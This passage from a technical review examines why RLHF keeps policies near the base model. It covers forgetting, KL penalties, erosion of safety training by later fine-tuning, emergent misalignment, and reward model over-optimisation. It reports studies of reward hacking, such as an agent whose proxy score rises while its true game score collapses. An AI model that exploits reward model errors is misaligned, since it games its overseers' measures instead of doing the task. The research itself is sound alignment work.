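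The theorem describes a tendency, and training can depart far from it, as happened with the Lean prover that kept repeating one proof. Suppose a base model is right half the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over 1,000 proofs. The filtered model is then 0.7 nats from the base model, while a policy that always writes the same correct proof is 7.6 nats from it.

Two groups have tried to find out why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One possible reason was that most reinforcement learning algorithms lower the probability of wrong answers, while SFT does not. Shenfeld and colleagues found that an on-policy method that ignored wrong answers kept old abilities about as well as GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT.

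Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested whether the KL penalty prevents forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On Countdown, SFT raised the largest Llama model's score by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. GRPO raised its Countdown score by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere. In most of the experiments, the penalty does not explain why models kept their old abilities, since setting β to 0 instead of 0.05 made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting. The exception was the Llama models trained on instruction following.

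They also ran a version of SFT in which the initial model wrote several responses to each prompt and they trained on the correct ones. These responses are samples from the filtered model, which was the best target in the digit experiment, but the language models still forgot severely. Training the smallest Llama model this way on general knowledge lowered its performance on other tasks by 34.6 points. Its forward KL from the base model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO.

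A target close to the base model is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if training overshoots it. A few samples per prompt represent the target poorly, and repeated training on them at a high learning rate can make the model favour those particular responses. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting but also left the model worse at the new task. Having the current model write new responses at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts) helped more. SFT then reached the same accuracy or better with mild forgetting or none, and this took less compute than sampling at every step.

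### Where the relation between distance and forgetting breaks down

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forgetting and forward KL across their models, methods and tasks, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Pooling unlike tasks may explain some of the gap between this figure and the 71% in the earlier study. GRPO on Countdown moved the smallest Llama model by a forward KL of 70.6 without lowering its performance on other tasks. SFT on instruction following moved the same model less, by 61.1, but lowered its performance on other tasks by 26.2 points. A distance that is safe for one task may therefore not be safe for another.

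Within a single task, greater divergence from the base model can also accompany less forgetting. In the general-knowledge experiment, SFT on a larger model's answers produced more divergence than SFT on the model's own answers (48.4 versus 39.3) but less forgetting (28.9 points versus 34.6). Divergence separated GRPO from both kinds of SFT but did not reliably rank the two kinds of SFT by forgetting.

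Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models to absorb new documents, either invented news reports or biomedical texts. Reinforcement learning is hard to use for this because raw documents come with no reward. For two models, they correlated the KL divergence on the documents with the declines in instruction following and mathematics. All four correlations were positive on the news reports, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four were negative on the biomedical texts, the lowest at −0.55.

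Each correlation is based on only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. The results show that the relation is hard to detect in this setting, but they are too noisy to refute it.

The same experiments directly tested adding a KL penalty to SFT, with β at 0.1. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the penalty prevented most of the loss in mathematics. Training on the news reports cut the model's mathematics score from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty, but only to 36.2 with it. The model also learned less, scoring 37.4 on questions about the news with the penalty and 44.6 without it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty did not help preserve instruction following. The score dropped from 85.3 to 68.1 without the penalty and to 64.9 with it.

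Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the losses were mostly in skills the models had gained after pretraining. Instruction tuning had raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score from 27.4 to 49.9, and fine-tuning on the news reports lowered it to 24.5. Scores that instruction tuning had barely changed also changed little after fine-tuning, including those on a set of difficult science questions. Across tasks, larger gains from instruction tuning went with larger losses later, with a correlation of at least 0.83 in three of the four models and 0.56 in the fourth. Fine-tuning seems to have pushed these models back towards their pretrained behaviour.

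Their own method makes KL the main training objective. A frozen copy of the model reads the opening of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model being trained must match those predictions without seeing the opening, so it has to learn what the opening said. With settings chosen to limit forgetting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 44.2 on questions about the news and 44.3 in mathematics. Ordinary SFT with a suitable learning rate scored 36.3 and 45.2. A better learning rate removed most of the forgetting in mathematics, and the new objective mainly allowed the model to learn more with similar forgetting.

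A large divergence can also leave a skill intact. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information between tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued from that model with reinforcement learning, and identified the heads that each version's answers depended on. The SFT model depended on about 52% of the heads that the base model did, and the final model on about 68%. The final model also kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model did, even though its outputs on tests of those abilities had a larger KL divergence from the base model's.

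This is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on output distance alone, because the researchers measured distance on the old tasks themselves. A model can change its wording a lot and still give the right answer. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the experiment does not compare the two methods from the same starting point, because the reinforcement learning started from the SFT model.

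### Drift on old prompts

The usual penalty measures how far the model has moved only on prompts from the current training run. Luo, Wang and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) that this makes it a poor defence against forgetting. Suppose a developer has trained a model on medical questions and now trains it on navigation. The penalty compares the old and new models' answers to navigation prompts, but not to medical questions. Because the same weights produce both sets of answers, training can change the medical answers while the penalty stays small.

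They derive a limit on the damage from the divergence on the old prompts. Let the old model answer medical questions, and at each token of its responses compute the forward KL between its next-token probabilities and the new model's. Call the average D. Then

loss in average reward ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

Here B is the largest possible difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and H is the maximum number of tokens in a response.

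The proof takes three steps. The average reward can change by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any one set of responses. This distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, by Pinsker's inequality. The KL divergence between whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token, which is H times D.

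Suppose an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so B is 1, and responses are 1,000 tokens long. If D is 0.0001 nats, the limit is 0.22, so accuracy can fall by at most 22 percentage points. If D is 0.002, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because accuracy can never fall by more than 100 points. For a single-token multiple-choice answer, the same D of 0.002 limits the loss to about 3 points.

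The bound therefore gives little assurance for long responses. It is only an upper limit, so a large D does not imply a large loss, and the results on attention heads do not contradict it. The bound is mainly useful for identifying the prompts on which staying close limits the loss. Divergence on current prompts can be used in place of divergence on old ones if the two sets are similar, or if a shift on one reliably accompanies a shift on the other. That may be why divergence on current prompts predicted forgetting so well in the digit experiment, where the old and new tasks never changed.

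Luo and colleagues tested the penalty on models that take both images and text. They trained each model on five tasks in succession: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that were unlikely to be in the models' pretraining data. They measured accuracy on each task just after the model had trained on it and again after all five. The table gives the averages for the two smaller models. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO, and CPO is their own method.

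| Model size and method | Just after training on each task (%) | After all five tasks (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO without penalty | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| 4B, GRPO with penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| 4B, GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| 4B, CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |
| 2B, GRPO without penalty | 55.90 | 44.29 | 11.61 |
| 2B, GRPO with penalty | 48.82 | 42.32 | 6.50 |
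| 2B, GSPO | 64.70 | 49.89 | 14.81 |
| 2B, CPO | 65.34 | 53.82 | 11.52 |

Reinforcement learning caused forgetting here, although SFT caused more, with a loss of about 22 points in both models. The researchers conclude that the ordinary penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. But in their results, the penalty reduced the loss by four to five points at both sizes. This also raised the 4B model's final accuracy, while the 2B model learned so much less with the penalty that its final accuracy was lower despite less forgetting. The penalty can therefore reduce forgetting, but sometimes only because the model learns less.

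CPO is designed to limit divergence from the old model on old prompts without keeping any of them. For small parameter changes, this divergence is roughly a weighted sum of the squared changes. The weights come from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the model's predictions. Computing these weights would require the old data, so CPO instead penalises further changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, on the assumption that they matter most to those tasks.

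In the 4B model, CPO nearly eliminated forgetting, and the measured divergence on old prompts was much lower than with GSPO. Average accuracy on outside benchmarks rose from 59.5 before training to 64.3, whereas unpenalised GRPO lowered it to 53.1. An 8B model gave similar results. In the 2B model, however, CPO lost almost as many points as unpenalised GRPO, and its final score was higher because it had learned more to begin with.

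The theory explains only part of this success. Protecting a random set of parameters left the 4B model's final accuracy at 56.2%, little better than GSPO, so the choice of parameters matters. But the theory leads to a penalty on squared changes, which reached only 57.4%. Penalising the absolute size of the changes instead, which keeps most of the protected parameters almost unchanged, raised accuracy to 67.3%. Luo and colleagues suggest that many small changes can otherwise add up.

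Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found much less forgetting in robot-control models. They trained the models on one task after another using GRPO and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Average performance on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 points in the first set of tasks and 1.0 points in the second, and rose by 2.4 points in the third. The models also got better at tasks they had never trained on. Penalizing changes to important parameters cut average success on the first set from 81% to 66% and did not measurably reduce forgetting, because there was already very little.

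The low forgetting depended on combining the large pretrained model, LoRA and on-policy training. When Hu and colleagues removed any one of them, forgetting increased significantly. The similarity of the tasks probably helped too. In each set, one robot arm handled objects in related ways, while the tasks in the other study ranged from textbook medicine to financial charts. A simulation by Chen and colleagues also suggests that similarity matters. They used a simple policy made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. On-policy training left the old curve almost intact when the new target was near, but it began to cause forgetting as they moved the target further away.

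### Whether a penalty protects earlier safety training

A model can also lose its ability to refuse dangerous requests. This ability deserves separate attention because people who later fine-tune the model rarely test for it and may not care about it.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems with no explicit penalty on distance from the safety-trained versions. Scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as that distance grew, and helpfulness had nearly collapsed at a KL of about 0.3 nats per token. Larger models lost less at the same distance. This is again a correlation, and it doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the loss.

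Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts too, a failure called emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several ways to prevent this during fine-tuning. A KL penalty and a method based on persona vectors (patterns of internal activity associated with character traits) each reduced misbehaviour outside the training domain by about 95%.

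The penalty also stopped models from learning some harmless things, since a strong penalty blocks legitimate changes of convention as readily as harmful ones. On the harder levels of a dataset called OpSwap, whose rules differ greatly from the conventions the base model knows, models trained with the penalty learned nothing meaningful.

The researchers preferred to mix carefully selected safety examples into the fine-tuning data. This also greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour, and models could still learn the harmless tasks. However, they could also still learn the narrow harmful behaviour in the training data, so the data still needs to be checked. As with InstructGPT, training on examples of the behaviour worth keeping worked better than a general penalty on change.

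Both defences depend on the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot make others use a penalty or add safety data. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore change the original safety training. They assume that later fine-tuning will keep the model within some KL divergence ρ of its starting point, and train for the lowest average reward that any policy within that range could have. For small ρ, this is approximately

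average reward − √(2ρ · variance of the reward)

The second term penalises a model that usually behaves well but occasionally behaves very badly. Rare failures matter because later training can make them common, though the rarer they are, the further that training has to move the model. If a model gives unsafe responses 1% of the time, the nearest policy that gives them half the time is 1.6 nats away. If the rate is 0.01%, the nearest such policy is 3.9 nats away.

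The researchers report that this preparation substantially reduced the loss of safety in later fine-tuning. It also helped preserve other skills. After further training on code, a mathematics model prepared this way had 22% higher accuracy on a mathematics benchmark than one trained with ordinary GRPO. The guarantee holds only within the assumed distance, and someone trying to remove the safety training can fine-tune the model beyond it.

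### When this reason holds

Closeness protects an ability if the reference model has that ability and the developer measures closeness on prompts that call for it. A developer who knows which abilities matter can collect such prompts, then either train on good responses to them or penalize differences from the reference model on them. Training on good responses has worked better so far, but a penalty needs only the prompts and the reference model, which is useful when no one has kept the original training data.

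The case for the ordinary penalty on current prompts is weaker. It is most plausible when the new task resembles the old ones, or when SFT on text from another source would otherwise move the model far from its base. In on-policy training on a single task with a reliable checker, the model often stays close enough without the penalty, which may only slow its learning. Over a long series of different tasks, the model does forget even with on-policy training, and the penalty gives partial protection, with a downside that varies by model.

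Even on prompts that draw on the abilities a developer wants to keep, a KL penalty preserves the reference model's errors along with its skills, unless the developer applies it only to correct answers. The divergence is still worth recording during training because it takes little compute to measure. A sudden rise within one task is a sign that old abilities may be at risk, though only tests of those abilities can show whether the model has lost them.

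## Does staying close keep a learned reward model accurate?

A model that keeps all its old abilities can still get worse at the new task if the reward model stops scoring its responses accurately. Developers fit a reward model to comparisons between responses, usually written by the base model. The fit minimises the average error over those responses, so the kinds of response that the base model almost never writes barely affect it. The reward model still scores such responses, but it extrapolates from different text. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write high-scoring responses, and the reward model overrates some of the highest-scoring ones.

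*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an extreme case from Atari games. The researchers took the reward model from their best run, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed.

### Errors that new comparisons would cure

Some reward model errors come from a shortage of data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyses a simple setting with a fixed list of possible responses. As the number of comparisons grows, the fitted reward converges to the true one, and the performance gap between the policy trained on it and the best policy shrinks.

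Other errors remain no matter how many of the base model's responses people compare. Suppose that longer answers are better throughout the range of lengths that the base model writes, but that extra length adds nothing beyond that range. A reward model may learn that longer is always better, and more comparisons between the base model's answers would only reinforce this error. Comparisons between the policy's very long answers would correct it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the more general point that when a reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, the best approximation for the base model's responses is usually not the best one for the policy's. RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons between the initial model's responses.

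Flawed judgements are different, because new comparisons reproduce them, as happened with the copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's current responses can show whether the policy's movement or the raters' judgement is at fault. The test needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the same raters, since their choices can't reveal a flaw in their judgement.

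### How the true reward changes with distance

Measuring the true reward throughout a training run takes many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

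They did this with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the model's weights stay fixed. They sampled n responses from the model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence from the base model of log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. Most of these runs had no KL penalty.

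With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Let d be the square root of KL(π || π0), and measure the gold reward R from the base model's average. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain rises faster at first when a is larger, and starts to fall sooner when b is larger. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The curve is flat near the top, so a KL divergence 50% above the best value loses only about 2% of the gain.

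Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and its predictions then matched results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models and more data both raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, in which the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The size of the policy mattered much less. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for one with 1.2 billion, which suggests that the safe distance from the base model depended mainly on the reward model.

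If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy reward keeps raising the true reward. With equal variances, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy. This kind of noise therefore can't explain the decline, which requires either a different kind, such as heavy-tailed errors, or errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues think the growing errors are mainly responsible.

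*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses β times the log-ratio as an implicit reward. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results from these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for the formula's logarithm.

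### Whether the penalty does more than stop training early

Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with several values of the KL penalty coefficient β. At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies earned more proxy reward than the unpenalised one but no more gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was spurious. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, as stopping the run would have done.

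If this holds generally, a developer can leave out the penalty, save copies of the model during training and keep the one that people judge best. A penalised run is more convenient in that it settles at some distance from the base model, while an unpenalised run keeps moving away. But choosing the penalty's strength, β, requires the same outside measure of quality as choosing when to stop.

The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the base model, so even the runs with β at 0 were somewhat restrained. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty. A given number of nats also means different things for different methods, since reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to reach its peak and to decline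 from it.

A penalty that only imitates early stopping should still help when nobody stops the run. The results in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fit this. Their method penalises a change in the size of the last layer's activations, which they found to accompany reward hacking. With GPT-4 judging responses to general instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 68% of comparisons with plain PPO and lost 12%. It won 51% and lost 20% against PPO with a KL penalty, which was therefore the stronger opponent.

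### How far a given amount of data lets the policy go

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose that the true rewards of all possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that people have made M comparisons, and that the policy may move K nats from the base model. Then

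gain in average true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

p is the share of all responses that are relevant to the prompt. The part with K is the trade-off between reward and divergence that also follows from the formula for the optimal policy. The part with M comes from counting responses: M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and the data carry no information about any others. The best of N draws from a bell curve is roughly σ·√(2 log N) above the average, so no policy can expect to gain more than that.

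The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p were 1, 600 comparisons would allow a divergence of about 7.1 nats, and 300,000 would allow 13.3. With 500 times as much data, the maximum gain would rise by only 37%.

To test the dependence on M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. √(log M) fit clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies.

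The finding that returns diminish steeply is solid within this set-up. However, the researchers added data only by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results do not show what more comparisons per prompt would do. They also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy. The theory explains why the true reward has a ceiling, but not why it declines after its peak. A reward model that made ideal use of its data would stop raising the true reward but would not lower it.

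### Why KL divergence is a weak guard against reward error

Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y. To carry its accuracy over from the base model's responses to the policy's, one reweights each response by the ratio of the two probabilities:

E_π[ |e| ] = E_π0[ (π/π0) · |e| ] ≤ √V · √( E_π0[e²] ), where V = E_π[ π/π0 ]

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The coverage coefficient V is the average of π/π0 over the policy's responses. It equals 1 when the two models are identical, and it is the chi-squared divergence up to a constant shift and scale. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a version of this bound for differences between rewards, because comparisons only provide information about those differences.

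In the three-response example, suppose that the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the base model's responses is 0.1:

| Policy | Reverse KL (nats) | V | Limit on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.16 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 2.2 | 35 | 0.59 |
| Always C | 4.6 | 100 | 1.00 |

V is at least the exponential of the KL divergence. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in one of their tasks, V is therefore at least 22,000, and the limit on the error is at least about 150 times the error on the base model's responses. Actual errors may be far smaller, but at such distances the limit is too loose to show that the reward model stays accurate.

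The same mathematics shows why a KL penalty gives weak protection. When the policy concentrates on a response that the base model rarely writes, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, but the possible error grows with the square root of that ratio, so for a rare enough response the error exceeds the penalty. A penalty of β·V, by contrast, grows faster than the error. If the typical error on the base model's responses is ε, the possible error minus this penalty is at most ε²/(4β), however far the policy moves.

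Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has four possible responses and 1,000 comparisons. A safe response has a base probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a base probability of 1 in 2,000, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in any comparison, so the data cannot show which of them is good. The fitted reward model may then score the wrong one higher.

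With β at 0.05, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless response a probability of 96%. Adding a chi-squared penalty with the same β cuts this to 0.5% and raises the safe response to over 99%. With the KL penalty alone, raising β to 0.15 partly fixes the problem, giving the safe response a probability of 94%. In a more complex example, it can be proved that no value of β is good enough.

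The χPO method changes one line of DPO. DPO's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the probability ratio, and χPO adds the ratio itself to the logarithm before multiplying by β. This amounts to penalising both the chi-squared and KL divergences. The chi-squared penalty controls the error, and the KL penalty keeps every response's probability above zero, which the derivation requires.

The guarantee is that, with n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of any alternative policy's by at most a constant times √(V*/n), where V* is the alternative's coverage coefficient. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent, so it is nearly useless.

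The guarantee requires that people's choices follow the usual logistic model of preferences, that the network can represent the ideal policy, and that the implicit rewards have a limited range. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, and the ideal β depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives each method's win rate against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

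| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At their best settings, the two methods perform equally well within the margin of error. A poor choice of β or too much training does far less damage to χPO. This is partly because the methods were compared at the same β, which restrains χPO more strongly and kept it much closer to the base model. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for a stronger penalty than for the particular form of χPO's penalty.

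### Letting the reward model follow the policy

A developer can also let the policy move and collect new comparisons of its outputs as it changes. The reward model then has to be accurate only near the current policy, so the relevant distance is how far the policy has moved since the reward model was last updated.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. Suppose that the developer retrains the reward model k times at equal intervals, so that each stage covers a distance of d/k. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the stages together give

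R = d·( a − b·log d + b·log k )

Refreshing therefore adds b·d·log k to the true reward. At the distance where a single run would peak, two stages give 69% more true reward than one, and four stages give 139% more. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so each additional refresh adds less than the one before. The constant a does not change, so refreshing does not address noise in the reward model. The researchers expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

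Refreshing the reward model gives a separate reason for restraint, which is to limit how fast the policy moves. If the policy moves far between refreshes, much of its training relies on scores that are already unreliable. If it moves slowly, the reward model can be updated in time, and the policy may eventually end far from the base model without harm. A limit on each update, or a penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the most recently compared responses, controls this speed better than a penalty on total distance from the base model.

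Experiments support retraining the reward model, with some limits. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation tended to decrease over rounds of retraining as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, although the gains diminished. Starting each round from the base policy was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. With other starting points, policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so staying close to the base model seems most valuable before the reward model is first retrained.

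*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points to a likely reason. Once a policy stops writing varied responses, people have no better alternatives to prefer, so their feedback can no longer easily correct the reward model's errors. For example, if the policy writes only in one overrated style, people can only compare responses in that style.

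New human comparisons are also expensive. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO, which sped up training and gave a higher true reward than a frozen reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models. When their scores differ, it can be a sign that the policy is producing unfamiliar text.

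### Seeking out regions where the reward is accurate

The remedies so far are based on the idea that the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the base model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead try to steer the policy towards regions far from the base model where the reward model is still accurate.

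They argue that reward errors often form sharp peaks, where a small change to a response greatly changes its score. If similar responses have similar true rewards, a large difference between their scores must be an error. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most 0.1, but their scores differ by more than 2. If 10% of the pairs the policy writes are like this, the reward model's average loss in predicting preferences is at least 0.025 nats higher than the true reward's.

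Gradient regularisation aims to avoid sharp peaks by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the objective. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the average reward fastest, and its length measures how fast. The method therefore favours parameters around which the reward is flat. It estimates the resulting correction to the gradient by taking a tiny step along the gradient, computing the gradient again and comparing the two.

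The proof covers policies that draw continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution, but language models choose discrete tokens. It also needs a measure of similarity between responses, which is hard to define for text. For language models, the evidence that staying close keeps a reward model accurate therefore comes from experiments.

Researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold reward model to measure the learned reward model's accuracy. They applied a KL penalty with reference resets, replacing the reference model with the current policy every 200 steps. After each reset, the gradient grew as the reward rose quickly, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the learned reward model's error on the policy's current responses also fell. This is a correlation within a run, but it shows that accuracy can recover while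 the policy stays far from the base model.

A second result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a reward model is accurate only near the base model. With strong gradient regularisation, the reward model was more accurate on a trained policy's responses than it had been on the initial model's. This did not happen with the KL penalty or with resets.

#### Why resets should be the same as a weaker penalty, and are not

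In theory, resetting the reference model is equivalent to lowering β. Each round multiplies the current reference distribution by exp(r/β), so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp( k·r(y)/β )

This is the optimum of a single round with a coefficient of β/k. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of C from 1% to 12% and then to 59%. One round at β = 0.5 also raises it to 59%.

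Ackermann and colleagues compared an ordinary run at β = 0.06 to a run with resets at β = 0.3. After 1,200 steps, the two had similar proxy rewards, roughly as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. The two policies must therefore have been different, and at least one was not at the theoretical optimum.

No fixed value of β matched the resets at any KL divergence. Lowering β in stages, so that the theoretical optimum was the same in every round, helped but still did not match them. The researchers suggest that continuing to train after the reward levels off lets the policy settle in a flat region, and that the next round's penalty then keeps it nearby. Consistent with this explanation, more steps between resets also improved the trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence, though 400 steps took too many resources to be practical.

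These results revise the 2022 finding that the gold reward depends only on how far the policy has moved. Two policies at the same KL divergence can differ greatly in true reward, depending on how they were trained.

Resets raised the win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 68.5% to 76.4% for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. For the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate rose from 54.1% to 70.2%, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter one it fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. Adding resets to DPO made little difference. The researchers suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid, but they did not test the explanation.

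#### Gradient regularisation against the KL penalty

The researchers then compared the methods on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements. They also trained models on school mathematics, using a small language model to judge whether answers were correct. For each model size, the table gives the percentage of comparisons won on instructions and the percentage of correct answers in mathematics.

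| Training | Instructions, 0.5B | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Mathematics, 0.5B | Mathematics, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No restraint | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

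Gradient regularisation did best in every column, without a KL penalty. On instructions, its lead over the KL penalty was small for the two smaller models. When the researchers repeated the procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with new reward models, the KL penalty's result varied from 25.1% to 38.5%, far more than the results differed between methods. Resets did best in the round with the most accurate reward model. Gradient regularisation's lead over the KL penalty was much larger on mathematics, but the researchers did not tune the strength of either method there.

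The instruction results also show that the KL penalty did more than stop the policy early. It beat training without restraint by 4 to 9 percentage points, even though every run in that comparison stopped at its best point. The algorithm may explain the difference from the 2022 experiments. PPO limits each update, whereas the version of GRPO used here made one unrestricted update per batch, so an explicit penalty could make more difference.

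When a program checked the mathematics answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 56.2%. There was no learned reward model to keep accurate, so the penalty mostly slowed learning.

Gradient regularisation could also fail by leading the policy into a broad, flat region where the reward model is wrong. The small gradient there would wrongly suggest that the reward model is accurate. The researchers saw no such case in their experiments.

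### When distance is a useful guide to accuracy

The argument for staying close is strongest when the reward model is frozen, its training comparisons came from the base model, and new labels are too expensive to collect. If the comparisons came from a mixture of other models, the reward model is most accurate on responses like theirs, and the base model's responses may be different. Once the reward model has been retrained on new comparisons, the argument also no longer favors staying close to the base model in particular.

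Developers can also measure the reward model's accuracy directly. They can have people compare a few hundred pairs of responses from the current policy, and as many from the base model, then check how often the reward model agrees with them on each set. If agreement is much lower for the current policy, they can retrain the reward model, stop the run or strengthen the penalty. If agreement is just as high but independent checks show the responses getting worse, the human judgements are flawed, and a more accurate reward model would only reproduce their flaws.

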